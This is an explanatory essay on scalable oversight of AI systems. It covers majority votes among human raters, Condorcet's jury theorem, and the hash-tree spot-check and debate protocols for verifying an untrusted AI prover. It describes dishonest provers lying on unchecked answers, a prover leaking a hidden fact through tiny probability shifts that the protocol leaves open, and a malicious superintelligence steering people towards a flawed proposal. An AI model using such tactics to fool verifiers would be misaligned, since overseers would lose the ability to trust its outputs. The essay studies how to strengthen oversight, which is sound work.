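# Making human judgments robust by redundancy: several raters, rephrased questions and majority votes

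## Human judges as part of a checking procedure

When no formula or test can settle whether an AI system has done its work well, developers rely on human judgment. People judge samples of the system's output, and the developer trains the system towards the output they approve of. This is practical for short output, but not when an expert would need days to read a single piece. Researchers working on *scalable oversight* look for ways to supervise AI systems on such tasks without requiring all that reading. One family of proposals makes human judgment part of a checking procedure that uses people's answers to a few questions to draw a conclusion about the whole output.

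People make mistakes, so the conclusion is only as reliable as the answers it rests on. An obvious remedy is *redundancy*, which means collecting more than one answer to each question, from several people or under several wordings, and taking the majority answer. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) suggested this in a single sentence of *How to Avoid Debate*. Whether it helps depends largely on what kind of mistakes people make.

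The usual example is a legal contract. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) imagined a developer who wants to train a language model to draft laws and contracts. Such texts refer to things in the real world, and people have to decide what the texts mean (in the worst case, a judge in court). Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so the developer wants to know that every passage is correct according to human judgment. But an expert has to read a whole contract carefully to produce one training label, and training takes a great many labels.

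Having an expert judge every passage is unreliable as well as expensive. Suppose a contract has 400 passages and an expert judges each one correctly 99 percent of the time, with independent errors. An expert who reads all 400 will make four errors on average and has about a 2 percent chance of making none. A single error can be enough to reject a sound contract or to accept one with a bad clause. Asking three experts about each passage would reduce these errors, but it would require 1,200 verdicts when the developer already can't afford 400.

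### Oracle, prover and verifier

In complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work a problem takes, an *oracle* is a black box that answers a computation's questions without revealing how it reached the answers. The *human oracle* is human judgment used in this role. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a computation as a set of plain-language instructions, some of which a machine can carry out alone and some of which require asking the oracle. For the contract, the instructions are to ask the oracle whether each passage is correct and to accept the contract if every answer is yes.

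The *prover* is the powerful party that claims a result, here the AI model with its finished contract. The *verifier* is the party that checks the claim without trusting the prover. It is weak because it has little time and can ask the oracle only a few questions. The two exchange messages. In a good protocol, an honest prover with a true claim can convince the verifier, and a prover with a false claim fails with high probability, whatever it tries.

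A person, called a *rater*, answers when the verifier consults the oracle. When the prover consults it, on Brown-Cohen and colleagues' reading, the model predicts what a person would answer, based on what it learned in training. The prover can therefore report 400 predicted verdicts without using any human time, and the verifier can do a *spot check* by picking one at random and putting the same question to a rater. The amount of human judgment needed depends only on how many questions the verifier asks.

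A weak verifier can check enormous mathematical computations by questioning a single untrusted prover. However, the results that establish this assume exact mathematical definitions, and the main ones become false once the computation may consult a black box. One response is to add a second prover. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, after which a human judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. The scheme relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

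### Random and systematic error

The word "oracle" suggests one fixed answer per question, and people do not behave like that. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore models the human oracle as a function

H: X → ΔY

where X is the set of possible questions, Y the set of possible answers, and ΔY the set of probability distributions over Y. Each question has its own distribution of answers, and asking a rater amounts to drawing one answer from it.

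A *random error* varies independently from one draw to the next. For example, one rater misreads a date and the next reads it correctly. A *systematic error* recurs whenever the question comes up, because the distribution puts most of its probability on the wrong answer. According to the post, a computation can overcome random error by taking enough samples, but it has to find different questions to ask to overcome systematic error.

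The raters who answer one question form a *panel*. For a yes-or-no question, let p be the share of the population that would answer correctly. If p is above one half, the majority of a large enough random panel will almost surely be right, but if p is below one half, enlarging the panel makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

### Stable answers and correct answers

An answer is *stable* if asking again with other raters or different wording gives the same answer. It is *accurate* if it is correct. People easily confuse the two because they tend to trust repeated answers.

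Surveys by Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, include a case of every combination. Kim tested what American employees know about the law on dismissal, which often gives a definite answer. If a worker has no contractual job security, an employer in any state but Montana may dismiss them for a good reason, a bad reason or no reason, unless the law prohibits the motive, as it does with discrimination.

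Nicholson's university press release, *Employees don't understand legal rights in firings*, reports that 92 percent of respondents in Kim's first survey, of more than 330 unemployed workers around St. Louis, knew that an employer may lawfully dismiss someone for poor work. Almost any panel would answer this question correctly.

An employer may lawfully dismiss someone out of personal dislike. *How Wrong Are Employees About Their Rights, and Why Does It Matter?* (Estlund, 2002) reports that 91.7 percent of people surveyed in Missouri, 88.1 percent in California and 90.6 percent in New York thought this was unlawful. The answer is very stable across the three groups, but a rater drawn at random from them is right only roughly one time in ten. The majority of three such raters is right even less often, less than 3 percent of the time.

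Fewer people are wrong about whether an employer may let people go when business is slow. In the St. Louis survey, 78.6 percent knew that this is allowed. On this question, taking the majority answer of three raters raises the chance of a correct answer from 79 to 88 percent. The procedure is the same for both questions, and a rater who is wrong about slow business may feel just as sure as one who is wrong about dislike.

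Kim explains the widespread mistake by arguing that employees assume the law forbids whatever fairness forbids, and many raters can share this reasoning. The mistake also persists when the question changes. Kim described an employer who fires a worker in order to hire someone cheaper, and between 81 and 86 percent of respondents, depending on the state, called this illegal. When the scenario included a personnel manual that reserved the right to discharge employees "at any time, for any reason, with or without cause", 63 to 70 percent still called it illegal. Fewer people made the mistake with the clause, but a majority vote would have been wrong either way.

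Answers are unstable when respondents split. Nicholson reports that among people who knew an employer may fire a worker to save on wages, between 45 and 58 percent wrongly believed that certain informal statements in an offer letter or a personnel manual create enforceable protection against such a dismissal. Two raters drawn from this group would contradict each other about half the time. A verifier who asks a well-informed rater gets an accurate answer, but it is unstable because the next rater may give the wrong one. A very large panel's majority vote would be stable, but it would be right if 45 percent held the mistaken belief and wrong if 58 percent did.

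A verifier can measure stability by asking again, but measuring accuracy requires an independent way of knowing the answer. Kim could check the survey answers against the law. A developer with a newly drafted contract usually has nothing to check against, and would see only that 92 percent of raters agree on the question about poor work and about 90 percent on the one about dislike. The developer could not tell from those two numbers which consensus is correct and which is mistaken.

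### Questions without a single correct answer

Many passages in a contract have no answer key, even in principle. In *False consensus bias in contract interpretation*, Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008) ran experiments with laypeople and judges. The lay participants read insurance scenarios on which courts had reached inconsistent results. If courts cannot agree whether an event falls under a policy's wording, a rater who disagrees with another has not necessarily made an error. A majority vote shows only which reading is most common, and it is hard to name any other fact it would track.

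Raters are also bad at noticing when they face a question of this sort. Solan and colleagues studied false consensus bias, the tendency to believe that one's own view is the predominant one when it is not. *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, a large-scale conceptual replication, again found that readers of a contract overestimate how many others share their interpretation. It also found that agreement varied substantially from item to item, for reasons the researchers could not explain. One rater's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether a passage is contested. The verifier can find out by asking several raters and recording how they split, a use of redundancy that has little to do with correcting errors. A clause that divides its readers 55 to 45 is arguably badly drafted whichever reading wins, and reporting only the majority verdict hides that.

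A rule can give such questions a definite answer. Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz (2017), in *Interpreting Contracts via Surveys and Experiments*, proposed using large surveys of representative respondents to resolve disputes over contract wording, adopting the meaning that a majority supports. This rule makes the most common reading the correct one, so the survey can be wrong only about which reading is most common.

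Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the whole distribution of raters' answers instead of a majority vote. In their worked example, a researcher wants a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn, leaving out studies with clear methodological flaws. The prover has to state how likely a person is to say that a given study has such a flaw. If it states three quarters and the opposing prover objects, the question goes to human raters. The first prover wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters, so disagreement among the raters can count in its favour.

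### Redundancy as a proposal

Doubts about debate led Chen and colleagues to redundancy. Debate needs two models of equal ability, at least one of them truthful, and they think this may be unrealistic, so they wanted a protocol with one prover. No such protocol can cover every computation that consults an oracle, because when the output depends on every oracle answer, the verifier has to check them all and saves no work. In one part of the paper, they therefore considered only computations that are *robust*, meaning roughly that the output stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. The verifier then needs to check only a sample of the answers.

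They argue that anything that depends on human judgment ought to meet this condition. Human judgment is error-prone, so an output that a few changed answers could overturn would not mean much. They add that many natural tasks could perhaps be made robust through redundancy. For example, one "might rephrase the question or ask multiple people and take the majority answer".

The paper proves theorems about computations that are already robust, but none about how repeated questions would produce a robust computation. In their conclusion, Chen and colleagues list a theoretical model of this idea among the open problems, along with experiments to find out which realistic oversight tasks are robust. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had left a related question open in 2023. Their protocol allows for an oracle whose answers vary at random, but they did not settle whether debate could cope with an oracle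 that is simply wrong on some questions.

The contract shows why the claim that redundancy produces robustness needs an argument. The contract requires all 400 passages to pass, so one changed verdict, 0.25% of the total, is enough to reverse the outcome. Using three raters per passage would make changed verdicts rarer, but a single one would still be enough to reverse the outcome.

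## Robust computations and why a few checks can suffice

A verifier who checks 40 of a contract's 400 passages at random has a one-in-ten chance of finding a single misreported verdict. Random checks usually find common errors but miss rare ones, so they help only when rare errors cannot change the outcome. Chen and colleagues turned that requirement into a definition and built a protocol on it.

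### Questions fixed in advance

In the simplest case, the input alone determines the questions put to the oracle. With a contract, the input is the text, and there is one question per passage. Let ℓ be the number of questions. An honest run on an input x produces a list of ℓ entries, each a question with the oracle's answer. Another list is *ε-close* to this one if it differs in at most εℓ entries. The computation is *ε-robust* if, on every input, replacing the honest list with any ε-close list leaves the output unchanged.

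A rule might accept a document of 10,000 passages if at least 8,000 are correct. With ε = 0.05, a close list may differ from the true one in up to 500 answers. If the oracle approves 9,000 passages, 500 changed answers still leave at least 8,500 approved, so the rule accepts the document. If the oracle approves 8,200, 201 changed answers can make the rule reject it.

The definition covers the worst case, so the output must stay the same on every input whichever 500 answers change, even if a dishonest prover picks them. The 8,000-passage rule is therefore 0.05-robust only if no document has between 7,500 and 8,499 approved passages, which a developer can hardly promise. This matters less in practice, because the protocol's protection against a false claim depends only on robustness for the document being checked. The verifier might wrongly accept a document with 7,700 approved passages, but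 one with 6,000 is as safe to check as if the rule were robust for every document.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Many tasks have no fixed list of questions. A lawyer reviewing a contract may first ask whether the buyer is a consumer, and the answer determines what to ask next. Suppose it determines all the other 9,999 questions in a computation. If a prover misreports the first answer and is honest from then on, only that answer is wrong. The oracle would answer the other 9,999 questions the same way, but they are the wrong questions to ask about this contract. If closeness meant counting the entries that differ from the honest list, the prover's list could be nearly 10,000 entries away, far outside the 500 that robustness covers.

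Chen and colleagues therefore construct close lists in batches. They take the oracle's true answers to the first batch of questions and change some of them. They use the changed answers to work out which questions the computation would ask next, take the oracle's true answers to these new questions, change some of those, and continue to the last batch. Only these deliberate changes count toward the limit, which is εℓ across all batches. The computation is ε-robust if its output is the same for every list that can arise this way. With only one batch, this is the earlier definition.

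This is a stricter test. A review that gives a different result depending on whether the buyer is a consumer fails it, even if errors in the thousands of later answers hardly matter. The same goes for any workflow with one pivotal early decision. (Whether asking the pivotal question several times would repair this is a separate matter.)

### The spot-check protocol

Chen and colleagues give a protocol with one prover for robust computations of either kind. It uses a *collision-resistant hash function*, which turns data of any length into a short string and for which nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that give the same string.

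1. The verifier picks a key for the hash function and sends it to the prover.
2. The prover runs the whole computation and lists all ℓ questions with their answers. It hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one short string is left, called the root. It sends the root to the verifier.
3. The prover convinces the verifier that it knows a list with this root, and that the computation, given the answers on the list, asks exactly the questions on the list and produces the claimed output.
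4. The verifier picks 2/ε positions on the list at random. The prover reveals the entries there, along with the intermediate hashes that connect each entry to the root.
5. The verifier puts each revealed question to the oracle. It accepts the claim if all the hashes fit and all the answers match.

The prover must send the root, which commits the prover to one list, before it learns which positions the verifier will check. Otherwise, it could answer those questions truthfully and lie about the rest. With 10,000 entries, the tree of hashes has 14 levels, so each revealed entry comes with only about 14 short strings.

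Step 3 connects the answers to the output. Without it, the verifier might confirm 40 correct answers that have nothing to do with the claimed result. The proof uses a method that Joe Kilian published in 1992, which works for ordinary computations but not for ones that consult an oracle. It applies here because the oracle's answers are already on the list, and a machine can calculate the rest. The prover must also show that it *knows* a suitable list, not just that one exists. Different lists can have the same short root, so proving only that a suitable list exists would establish very little.

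The cryptography saves machine time but does not reduce the number of questions that people have to answer. If the verifier's computer can repeat the machine part of the work, the prover can send the full list instead. The computer then reruns the computation with the listed answers, and the verifier asks raters 2/ε randomly chosen questions. This would be easy for a list of 10,000 entries, and the check would not depend on any hash function, because the prover cannot change a list after sending it in full.

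### Forty checks for 10,000 questions

Suppose the computation asks 10,000 questions and is 0.05-robust. A false output then requires more than 500 wrong answers on the prover's list. The verifier makes 2/0.05 = 40 checks, and each has more than a 5 percent chance of hitting a wrong answer. The probability that all of them miss is at most

(1 − ε)^(2/ε) = 0.95^40 ≈ 0.129

or about 13 percent. Chen and colleagues state the overall guarantee more loosely: a false claim succeeds with probability at most one half. Their figure includes the tiny chance that the prover breaks the cryptography, and then they round up generously. A verifier who wants more certainty can make more checks. Ninety would bring the 13 percent down to 1 percent, and 135 would bring it down to 0.1 percent.

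The number of checks depends heavily on ε but not on the number of questions. Forty checks would also be enough for ten million questions, as long as the computation is still 0.05-robust. A computation that tolerates 1 percent of wrong answers needs 200 checks, and one that tolerates 0.1 percent needs 2,000. If a computation has 10,000 questions and tolerates only two wrong answers, it needs 10,000 checks, so the verifier might as well ask every question.

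The developer also has to know ε, because the protocol assumes a value for it and cannot test it. A prover with 100 wrong answers out of 10,000 passes 40 checks about two times in three. This is harmless if the computation is 0.05-robust. But if the developer overestimated its robustness and those 100 answers change the outcome, the verifier will probably accept a false result.

Using people as the oracle also creates a problem for honest provers. Chen and colleagues model the oracle as a function with one fixed answer per question, which the prover can also consult, so an honest prover's list always matches. In practice, the prover has to predict what raters will say, and a rater's answer can differ because the prediction was wrong or the rater made a mistake. If this happens independently on 5 percent of questions, an honest prover passes all 40 checks only 13 percent of the time. A prover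 whose list is 5 percent wrong has at most the same chance of passing when the oracle makes no mistakes. With mismatches on 1 percent of questions, the honest prover passes 67 percent of the time.

The protocol therefore needs stable answers, and redundancy could help provide them. If individual raters independently depart from the predicted answer 5 percent of the time, a majority vote of three raters departs from it only 0.7 percent of the time. The honest prover's chance of passing rises to about 75 percent, but the verifier needs 120 answers instead of 40. Alternatively, the verifier could allow a few mismatches, but it would need more checks to tell honest provers from dishonest ones.

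### Provers with unlimited computing power

The hash-tree protocol is secure only against provers that run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A prover with unlimited computing power could find two lists with the same root and reveal entries from either one as needed. Computer scientists call a protocol with this limited security an *argument* and reserve *proof* for protocols that are secure against any prover. An AI system has finite computing power, so the limitation may be acceptable if the system cannot break the hash function.

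For robust computations, Chen and colleagues also give two protocols that are proofs in the strict sense. In the table, σ sets the level of certainty, d is the number of batches of questions, and D is the depth of the computation, meaning the length of its longest chain of dependent steps. The entries for the two proofs omit constant factors and, except for the first query count, logarithmic factors.

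| Protocol | Questions put to the oracle | Rounds of messages | Chance that a false claim succeeds | Secure against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof, questions fixed in advance | σ/ε | D | at most 2^(−σ) | any prover |
| Proof, questions in d batches | σd/ε | dD | at most 2^(−σ) | any prover |
| Hash-tree argument, either kind of question | 2/ε | a constant number | at most 1/2 | polynomial-time provers |

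Both proofs rely on an *interactive proof of proximity*, in which the verifier reads only a few positions of a long string and only has to reject strings that are far from every acceptable one. Robustness makes this weak guarantee sufficient. If the true output is "reject", every list that leads to "accept" differs from the true list in more than a fraction ε of its entries, so the true list is far from every acceptable one.

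The verifier does not have the true list, so it has to request entries from the prover. It checks each answer with the oracle, and the prover shows in a separate proof that the questions follow from the input. When questions depend on earlier answers, that proof would itself involve the oracle. The protocol therefore works backwards through the batches, with one proof of proximity for each. The prover also has to send a checksum of every batch at the start, because otherwise it could switch between several lists close to the true one and pick whichever made the next batch appear correct.

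Unlimited security requires more machine work from the verifier. In the hash-tree argument, the verifier's running time does not grow with the number of questions, apart from logarithmic factors. In the proofs, it includes a term proportional to εℓD, which is 500 times the depth D when ε = 0.05 and there are ℓ = 10,000 questions. A more robust computation needs fewer human answers but makes this term larger.

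### Why some assumption is necessary

A computation might ask 10,000 yes-or-no questions and output whether the number of yes answers is even. Changing any one answer reverses the output. If the prover lies once, 40 random checks have a 0.4 percent chance of finding the lie, and the verifier would need 5,000 checks for a 50 percent chance.

A cleverer protocol would not solve this in general. Chen and colleagues cite *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) as proof that no single-prover system of this kind covers every computation with an oracle. ("ROM" stands for random oracle model.) They explain the intuition with an output that depends on every answer from a random oracle, whose answers behave like independent coin flips. Knowing 9,999 of the answers then tells the verifier nothing about the last one, and there is no mathematical relation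 between the answers to test, so the verifier has to ask every question.

Human judgments are partly predictable. Someone who has seen raters approve 200 standard payment clauses can make a good guess about the next. The impossibility result therefore leaves room for protocols that exploit regularities in how people judge, but proving anything about such a protocol would require an exact description of the regularity. Chen and colleagues give a protocol for one very regular kind of oracle, whose answers follow a low-degree polynomial. Here the computation does not have to be robust, and the verifier needs only one oracle query. They regard this as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn, but nobody has shown that human judgment resembles a low-degree polynomial.

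Debate adds a second prover so that the computation does not have to be robust. In the simplest version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one prover writes out every step of the computation, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and the verifier checks only that step. One question is enough even for the even-or-odd computation, because the opponent finds the single lie that random checks would miss. But debate needs an opponent that is able to find the lie and willing to point it out.

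### Answers as probabilities

The simple version of debate still assumes one fixed answer per question. To allow for raters who disagree, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give each question a probability that a rater says yes. This creates a new difficulty, because tiny errors in many probabilities can add up over a long computation. They rule this out with a condition on the computation, which they call *K-Lipschitz*. Let M be the computation, O the oracle and O′ any other oracle. The condition is that, for every input x,

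|P[M with O outputs 1] − P[M with O′ outputs 1]| < K · max |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|

where the maximum runs over all questions z. In words, if no question's probability of a yes differs by more than one percentage point between the two oracles, the probability that the computation outputs 1 differs by less than K points.

An ε-robust computation can withstand a few answers that change completely, while a K-Lipschitz computation with small K can withstand small changes to all the probabilities at once. A computation that picks one passage of a document at random and returns a rater's verdict on it has a K of about 1, because its output probability is the average over all passages. The rule that all 400 passages of a contract must pass does badly on both measures. If raters are certain to approve every passage, K for this rule is 400, because lowering every approval probability by a small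 amount lowers the contract's probability of passing by almost 400 times that amount.

The number of questions the verifier has to ask grows with K². K is at most a constant times the number of steps in the computation, but the protocol saves work only if K grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps.

In the caffeine review, for example, the first prover works through the researcher's plan step by step and gives a probability of three quarters that a person would see a clear flaw in one study. The two provers then generate a random number between 0 and 1 that neither can control alone. If the number is at most three quarters, the study counts as flawed, and the first prover goes on to the next step.

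If the second prover objects, the computation stops and the verifier asks raters about only the disputed study. If the second prover never objects, the verifier accepts the final output without consulting anyone. The verifier therefore estimates at most one probability, however many studies the review covers.

It has to estimate this probability very precisely, though. The protocol sets d = 150K, rounded up, and the first prover loses if the share of raters who see the flaw differs from its claim by 1/(4d) or more. For K = 1 this is 1/600, or a sixth of a percentage point, so the claim of three quarters survives only if the share lies between about 74.8 and 75.2 percent. With 100 raters, exactly 75 would have to see the flaw. Even if the claim is perfectly correct, this happens only about 9 percent of the time. To make such accidents rare, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have the verifier collect

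r = 192 · d² · log 100 = 192 · 150² · 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million

answers to this one question, using natural logarithms.

With so many answers, a verifier could run a 10,000-question computation almost 2,000 times. The constants are not optimised, and Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard bound for averages, gives the same accuracy with a sixth as many answers, about 3.3 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem with different constants in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and they advise readers to trust the Lean constants if in doubt. The theorem shows that, for a fixed K, the number of human answers stays the same whether the computation has a thousand steps or a trillion. It is not a practical recipe for reviewing a few dozen studies. Its certainty is also modest, since the verifier accepts true claims with a probability of at least 3/5 and false ones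 with a probability of at most 2/5. The standard way to widen the gap is to repeat the whole protocol and take the majority outcome, which requires several times as many answers.

All of these numbers depend on the assumption that repeated answers are independent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues build this assumption into their model of the oracle, and Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, state that it applies even when the verifier repeats the same question. Without independence, the statistical bound behind the 19.9 million does not hold. Suppose a widely read article about bad caffeine studies appears in the week of the survey and moves the share of people who see a flaw from 75 to 76 percent. This one-point error is six times the tolerance, and collecting more answers that week will not reduce it.

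The tolerance also leaves the prover some freedom. Holland and colleagues studied a prover that shifts all its stated probabilities slightly in one direction, depending on a hidden fact. Shifts of less than 1/(16d), or 1/2400 for K = 1, barely affect its chance of winning, but over many rounds they can reveal a good deal about the hidden fact to anyone who reads the debate record. The protocol checks the final output and leaves this side channel open.

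### Checking against the oracle

Both protocols judge correctness by what the oracle would say. About 90 percent of surveyed employees wrongly thought that an employer may not dismiss someone out of personal dislike. In a spot check on this question, a prover would usually pass if it reported "unlawful" and fail if it reported the correct legal answer. In the debate protocol, an honest prover would have to give the mistaken answer a probability of about 0.9. A model trained on the results would learn to predict the mistake.

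Robustness gives some protection against a mistaken oracle. If a computation is 0.05-robust and the oracle is wrong on at most 5 percent of the questions, correct answers would have produced the same output. But systematic errors can exceed this margin because they affect whole kinds of question. If 600 of the 10,000 questions depend on the rule about dismissal and the oracle gets all of them wrong, it is wrong on 6 percent, and the verifier may confirm a false result even though every check passes. Protecting the output against such an oracle takes a different kind of protocol.

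## Majority votes when raters err independently

If raters make mistakes independently of one another, a majority vote removes most of the mistakes with a small panel. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, explained why in a 1785 essay on majority decisions. His result, *Condorcet's jury theorem*, has three premises:

- The question has two possible answers, and one of them is correct.
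- Every rater has the same probability p of giving the correct answer, and p is greater than one half.
- Raters err independently, so one rater's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely.

Under these assumptions, adding two raters to an odd-sized panel always makes its majority more likely to be right, and that probability approaches 1 as the panel grows.

Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, give a short proof. Two extra raters can change the result only if the existing panel is split by a single vote. They rescue a panel that is one vote short if both are right, and they spoil a panel that is one vote ahead if both are wrong. Write q for 1 − p, the chance that a rater errs, and n = 2m + 1 for the size of the panel. The chance of a correct majority then rises by

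C(n, m) · (pq)^(m+1) · (p − q)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m raters out of n. This is positive if p is above one half and negative if p is below it, which is why a larger panel does worse on questions that most people get wrong.

### How quickly the errors disappear

The majority is wrong if at least m + 1 of the n raters are wrong, and the binomial distribution gives the probability:

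P(majority wrong) = Σ C(n, k) · q^k · p^(n−k), summed over k from m + 1 to n

If each rater in a panel of three errs 10 percent of the time, exactly two err with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 2.7 percent, and all three err with probability 0.1 percent. The majority is therefore wrong in 2.8 percent of cases. The last two columns of the table show this vote applied to all 400 passages of the contract.

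| Raters per question | Majority wrong | Average number of wrong verdicts in 400 | Chance that all 400 are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 11 | 0.001% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 3.4 | 3% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 1.1 | 34% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 0.36 | 70% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 0.12 | 89% |
| 13 | 0.01% | 0.04 | 96% |

Paying for an even number of raters wastes money. If a coin toss decides ties, a panel of four is right exactly as often as a panel of three.

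A panel of five is very likely to be right on any one question, but on average it gets three or four of the contract's verdicts wrong. To have at least a 95 percent chance that every verdict is right, the developer needs 13 raters per question for 400 questions, 19 for 10,000 and 29 for a million. The required panel size grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of questions.

An exponential bound shows where the logarithm comes from. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, use the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound

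P(majority wrong) ≤ (4pq)^(n/2)

which is 0.6^n when raters err 10 percent of the time. For nine raters, this gives 1 percent, about eleven times the true figure, but it falls exponentially as the panel grows. With ℓ questions, the chance that any majority is wrong is at most ℓ · 0.6^n. To keep this below a target δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ ln(ℓ/δ) / ln(1/0.6)

raters on each question. Ten times as many questions therefore require only four or five more raters per question. A weaker bound would give no such reassurance. Shteingart and colleagues prove that the majority approaches certainty by using Chebyshev's inequality, which guarantees only that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If errors really shrank that slowly, twice as many questions would require panels twice as large.

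Having 19 raters answer each of 10,000 questions still requires 190,000 answers. A verifier who makes 40 spot checks has to get only those 40 questions right. With nine raters per question, or 360 answers in total, the chance of getting all 40 right is about 96 percent.

Panels also have to be much larger when raters are only slightly better than a coin toss. A looser form of Hoeffding's inequality bounds the majority's error by e^(−2n(p − ½)²), so halving the raters' margin above 50 percent accuracy roughly quadruples the panel needed. If raters are right 90 percent of the time, five of them bring the error below 1 percent. Reaching that level takes about 130 raters if they are right 60 percent of the time, and about 540 if they are right 55 percent of the time. Kim's question about informal promises of job security would therefore need several hundred raters even if only 45 percent of raters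 held the mistaken belief.

### Unequal raters and more than two answers

Real raters differ in ability, and many questions have more than two possible answers. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) credits Owen and colleagues (1989) with showing that the majority of a large panel is still almost certain to be right if the raters' average accuracy is above one half. It credits List and Goodin (2001) with extending the theorem to several options. With several options, the answer with the most votes wins, and the correct answer only has to be more popular than each wrong one. Raters who are right 40 percent of the time are therefore accurate enough for a large panel to be reliable if two wrong answers attract 30 percent each.

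However, Owen and colleagues' result is about large panels, and a small panel can do worse than its best member. If one rater is right 90 percent of the time and two others are right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right only 79 percent of the time. The developer would do better to ask only the best rater or give that rater's vote more weight.

### What the vote margin adds

The table gives the majority's accuracy before anyone has voted. Once the votes are in, a narrow margin means the majority is less likely to be right. In an example from Sasahara and colleagues, 14 advisers are each right 70 percent of the time. The majority is right 93.8 percent of the time overall, but only 84.5 percent of the time when the vote splits 8 to 6.

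Under Condorcet's premises, the vote counts affect the odds that an answer is correct only through the difference between them. Each vote for an answer multiplies the odds in its favour by p/q, and each vote against divides them by the same amount, so opposing votes cancel. If raters are 70 percent accurate, a lead of two votes multiplies the odds by (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, whether the split is 8 to 6, 51 to 49 or 2 to 0.

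Most errors occur in close votes. When three raters each err 10 percent of the time, they split 2 to 1 on 27 percent of questions, and those questions account for 96 percent of the majority's mistakes. A unanimous panel of three is wrong only about once in 730 cases. The verifier could therefore collect answers until one leads by three votes, which happens sooner on easy questions than on contested ones. This procedure has the same error rate as a unanimous panel of three, about 0.14 percent, and needs fewer than four answers per question on average. A fixed panel of seven makes twice as many mistakes.

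That opposing votes cancel out also explains why the majority answer is a sensible choice. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, treats each vote as an imperfect observation of a fact and looks for the answer that would make the observed votes most probable, called the *maximum likelihood estimate*. With two options and equally accurate, independent voters, this is always the majority's answer.

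If one answer is much more likely from the start, the minority's answer can still be the most probable one. Shteingart and colleagues assume that both answers are equally likely beforehand, which is rarely true of contracts. Suppose 8 of the 400 passages are faulty, and raters err 10 percent of the time on sound and faulty passages alike. A majority of three would flag almost all of the 8 faulty passages and about 11 of the 392 sound ones. A passage that only two of the three raters call faulty has only about a 16 percent chance of being faulty, compared with 94 percent if all three call it faulty. A developer who sees only "flagged by majority" cannot tell whether the vote was two to one or unanimous.

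Some disagreement is normal even in a very good panel. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that with 20 advisers who are each right 90 percent of the time, at least two dissent in about 61 percent of cases, although the majority is almost never wrong. A split is therefore weak evidence that a question is flawed.

We also cannot tell from the votes alone whether p, each rater's chance of being right, is above one half. A panel whose members are right 30 percent of the time produces each vote margin just as often as one whose members are right 70 percent of the time. But an 8 to 6 majority has an 84.5 percent chance of being right in the better panel and a 15.5 percent chance in the worse one.

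### Reliability amplification

In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a similar vote among copies of an AI system. He worried that combining many weak agents into a stronger one would make failure more likely. If each of ten agents has a 1 percent chance of acting maliciously, and one malicious agent can spoil the result, the combination fails about 10 percent of the time. Building larger systems out of such combinations would soon make failure almost certain. Christiano therefore looked for a way to turn an agent that usually works into one that fails much less often, which he called *reliability amplification*.

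In the simplest version, three agents discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each agent then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the procedure picks at random among those with the most votes. If each agent is malicious with probability ε, at least two of the three are malicious with probability 3ε² − 2ε³. This is the same formula as for three raters, and it gives 2.8 percent when ε is 10 percent.

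The difficult case is when exactly one of the three agents is malicious, which happens with probability close to 3ε. If the two good agents always recognise each other's proposals as good, they outvote the malicious one, and the overall failure rate falls from ε to the order of ε². If they cannot tell good proposals from bad ones at all, the procedure picks the malicious proposal a third of the time, and the failure rate stays at about ε. Christiano expected a result in between, with the vote reducing the failure rate by a constant factor.

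How much majority voting helps depends on how often each agent fails. If each agent fails 0.1 percent of the time, a combination of ten fails about 1 percent of the time. A perfect vote among three such combinations lowers this to 0.03 percent, making the larger system safer than a single agent. But if each agent fails 1 percent of the time, the combination fails about 10 percent of the time, and the vote only lowers this to 2.8 percent, which is still worse than a single agent.

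Engineers have long protected calculations from faults by running them three times and taking the majority result. Christiano listed three ways his problem is harder.

**There may be no unique answer.** Correct runs of a calculation all agree, but good agents can propose different good actions. Suppose each copy of an agent picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies that pick good answers cannot agree on one, no vote can bring the failure rate below 1 percent. Long tasks make this worse. If three agents each have a different plan, choosing one agent's first step commits the others to a plan they may not understand, and they cannot take over if that agent later fails. To be able to take over, they would first have to agree on a plan that any of them could continue. Human raters face the same problem when asked how to redraft a clause, which is one reason to ask them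 yes-or-no questions instead.

**The agents may have unequal abilities.** A faulty computer in a group of three has one vote and no influence over the other two. A malicious superintelligence in a discussion with two people also has only one vote, but it could dominate the discussion. Even if it can't get its own proposal accepted, it could steer the people towards whichever of the other two proposals has a flaw they can't see.

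Christiano's agents have to spend part of a fixed time arguing and criticising one another's proposals, so each has less time to think about the decision itself. He did not know whether the vote would make up for this. Running a calculation three times takes three times as much computation, but each run is as good as before. Raters who answer separately don't spend time arguing, and they also don't influence one another.

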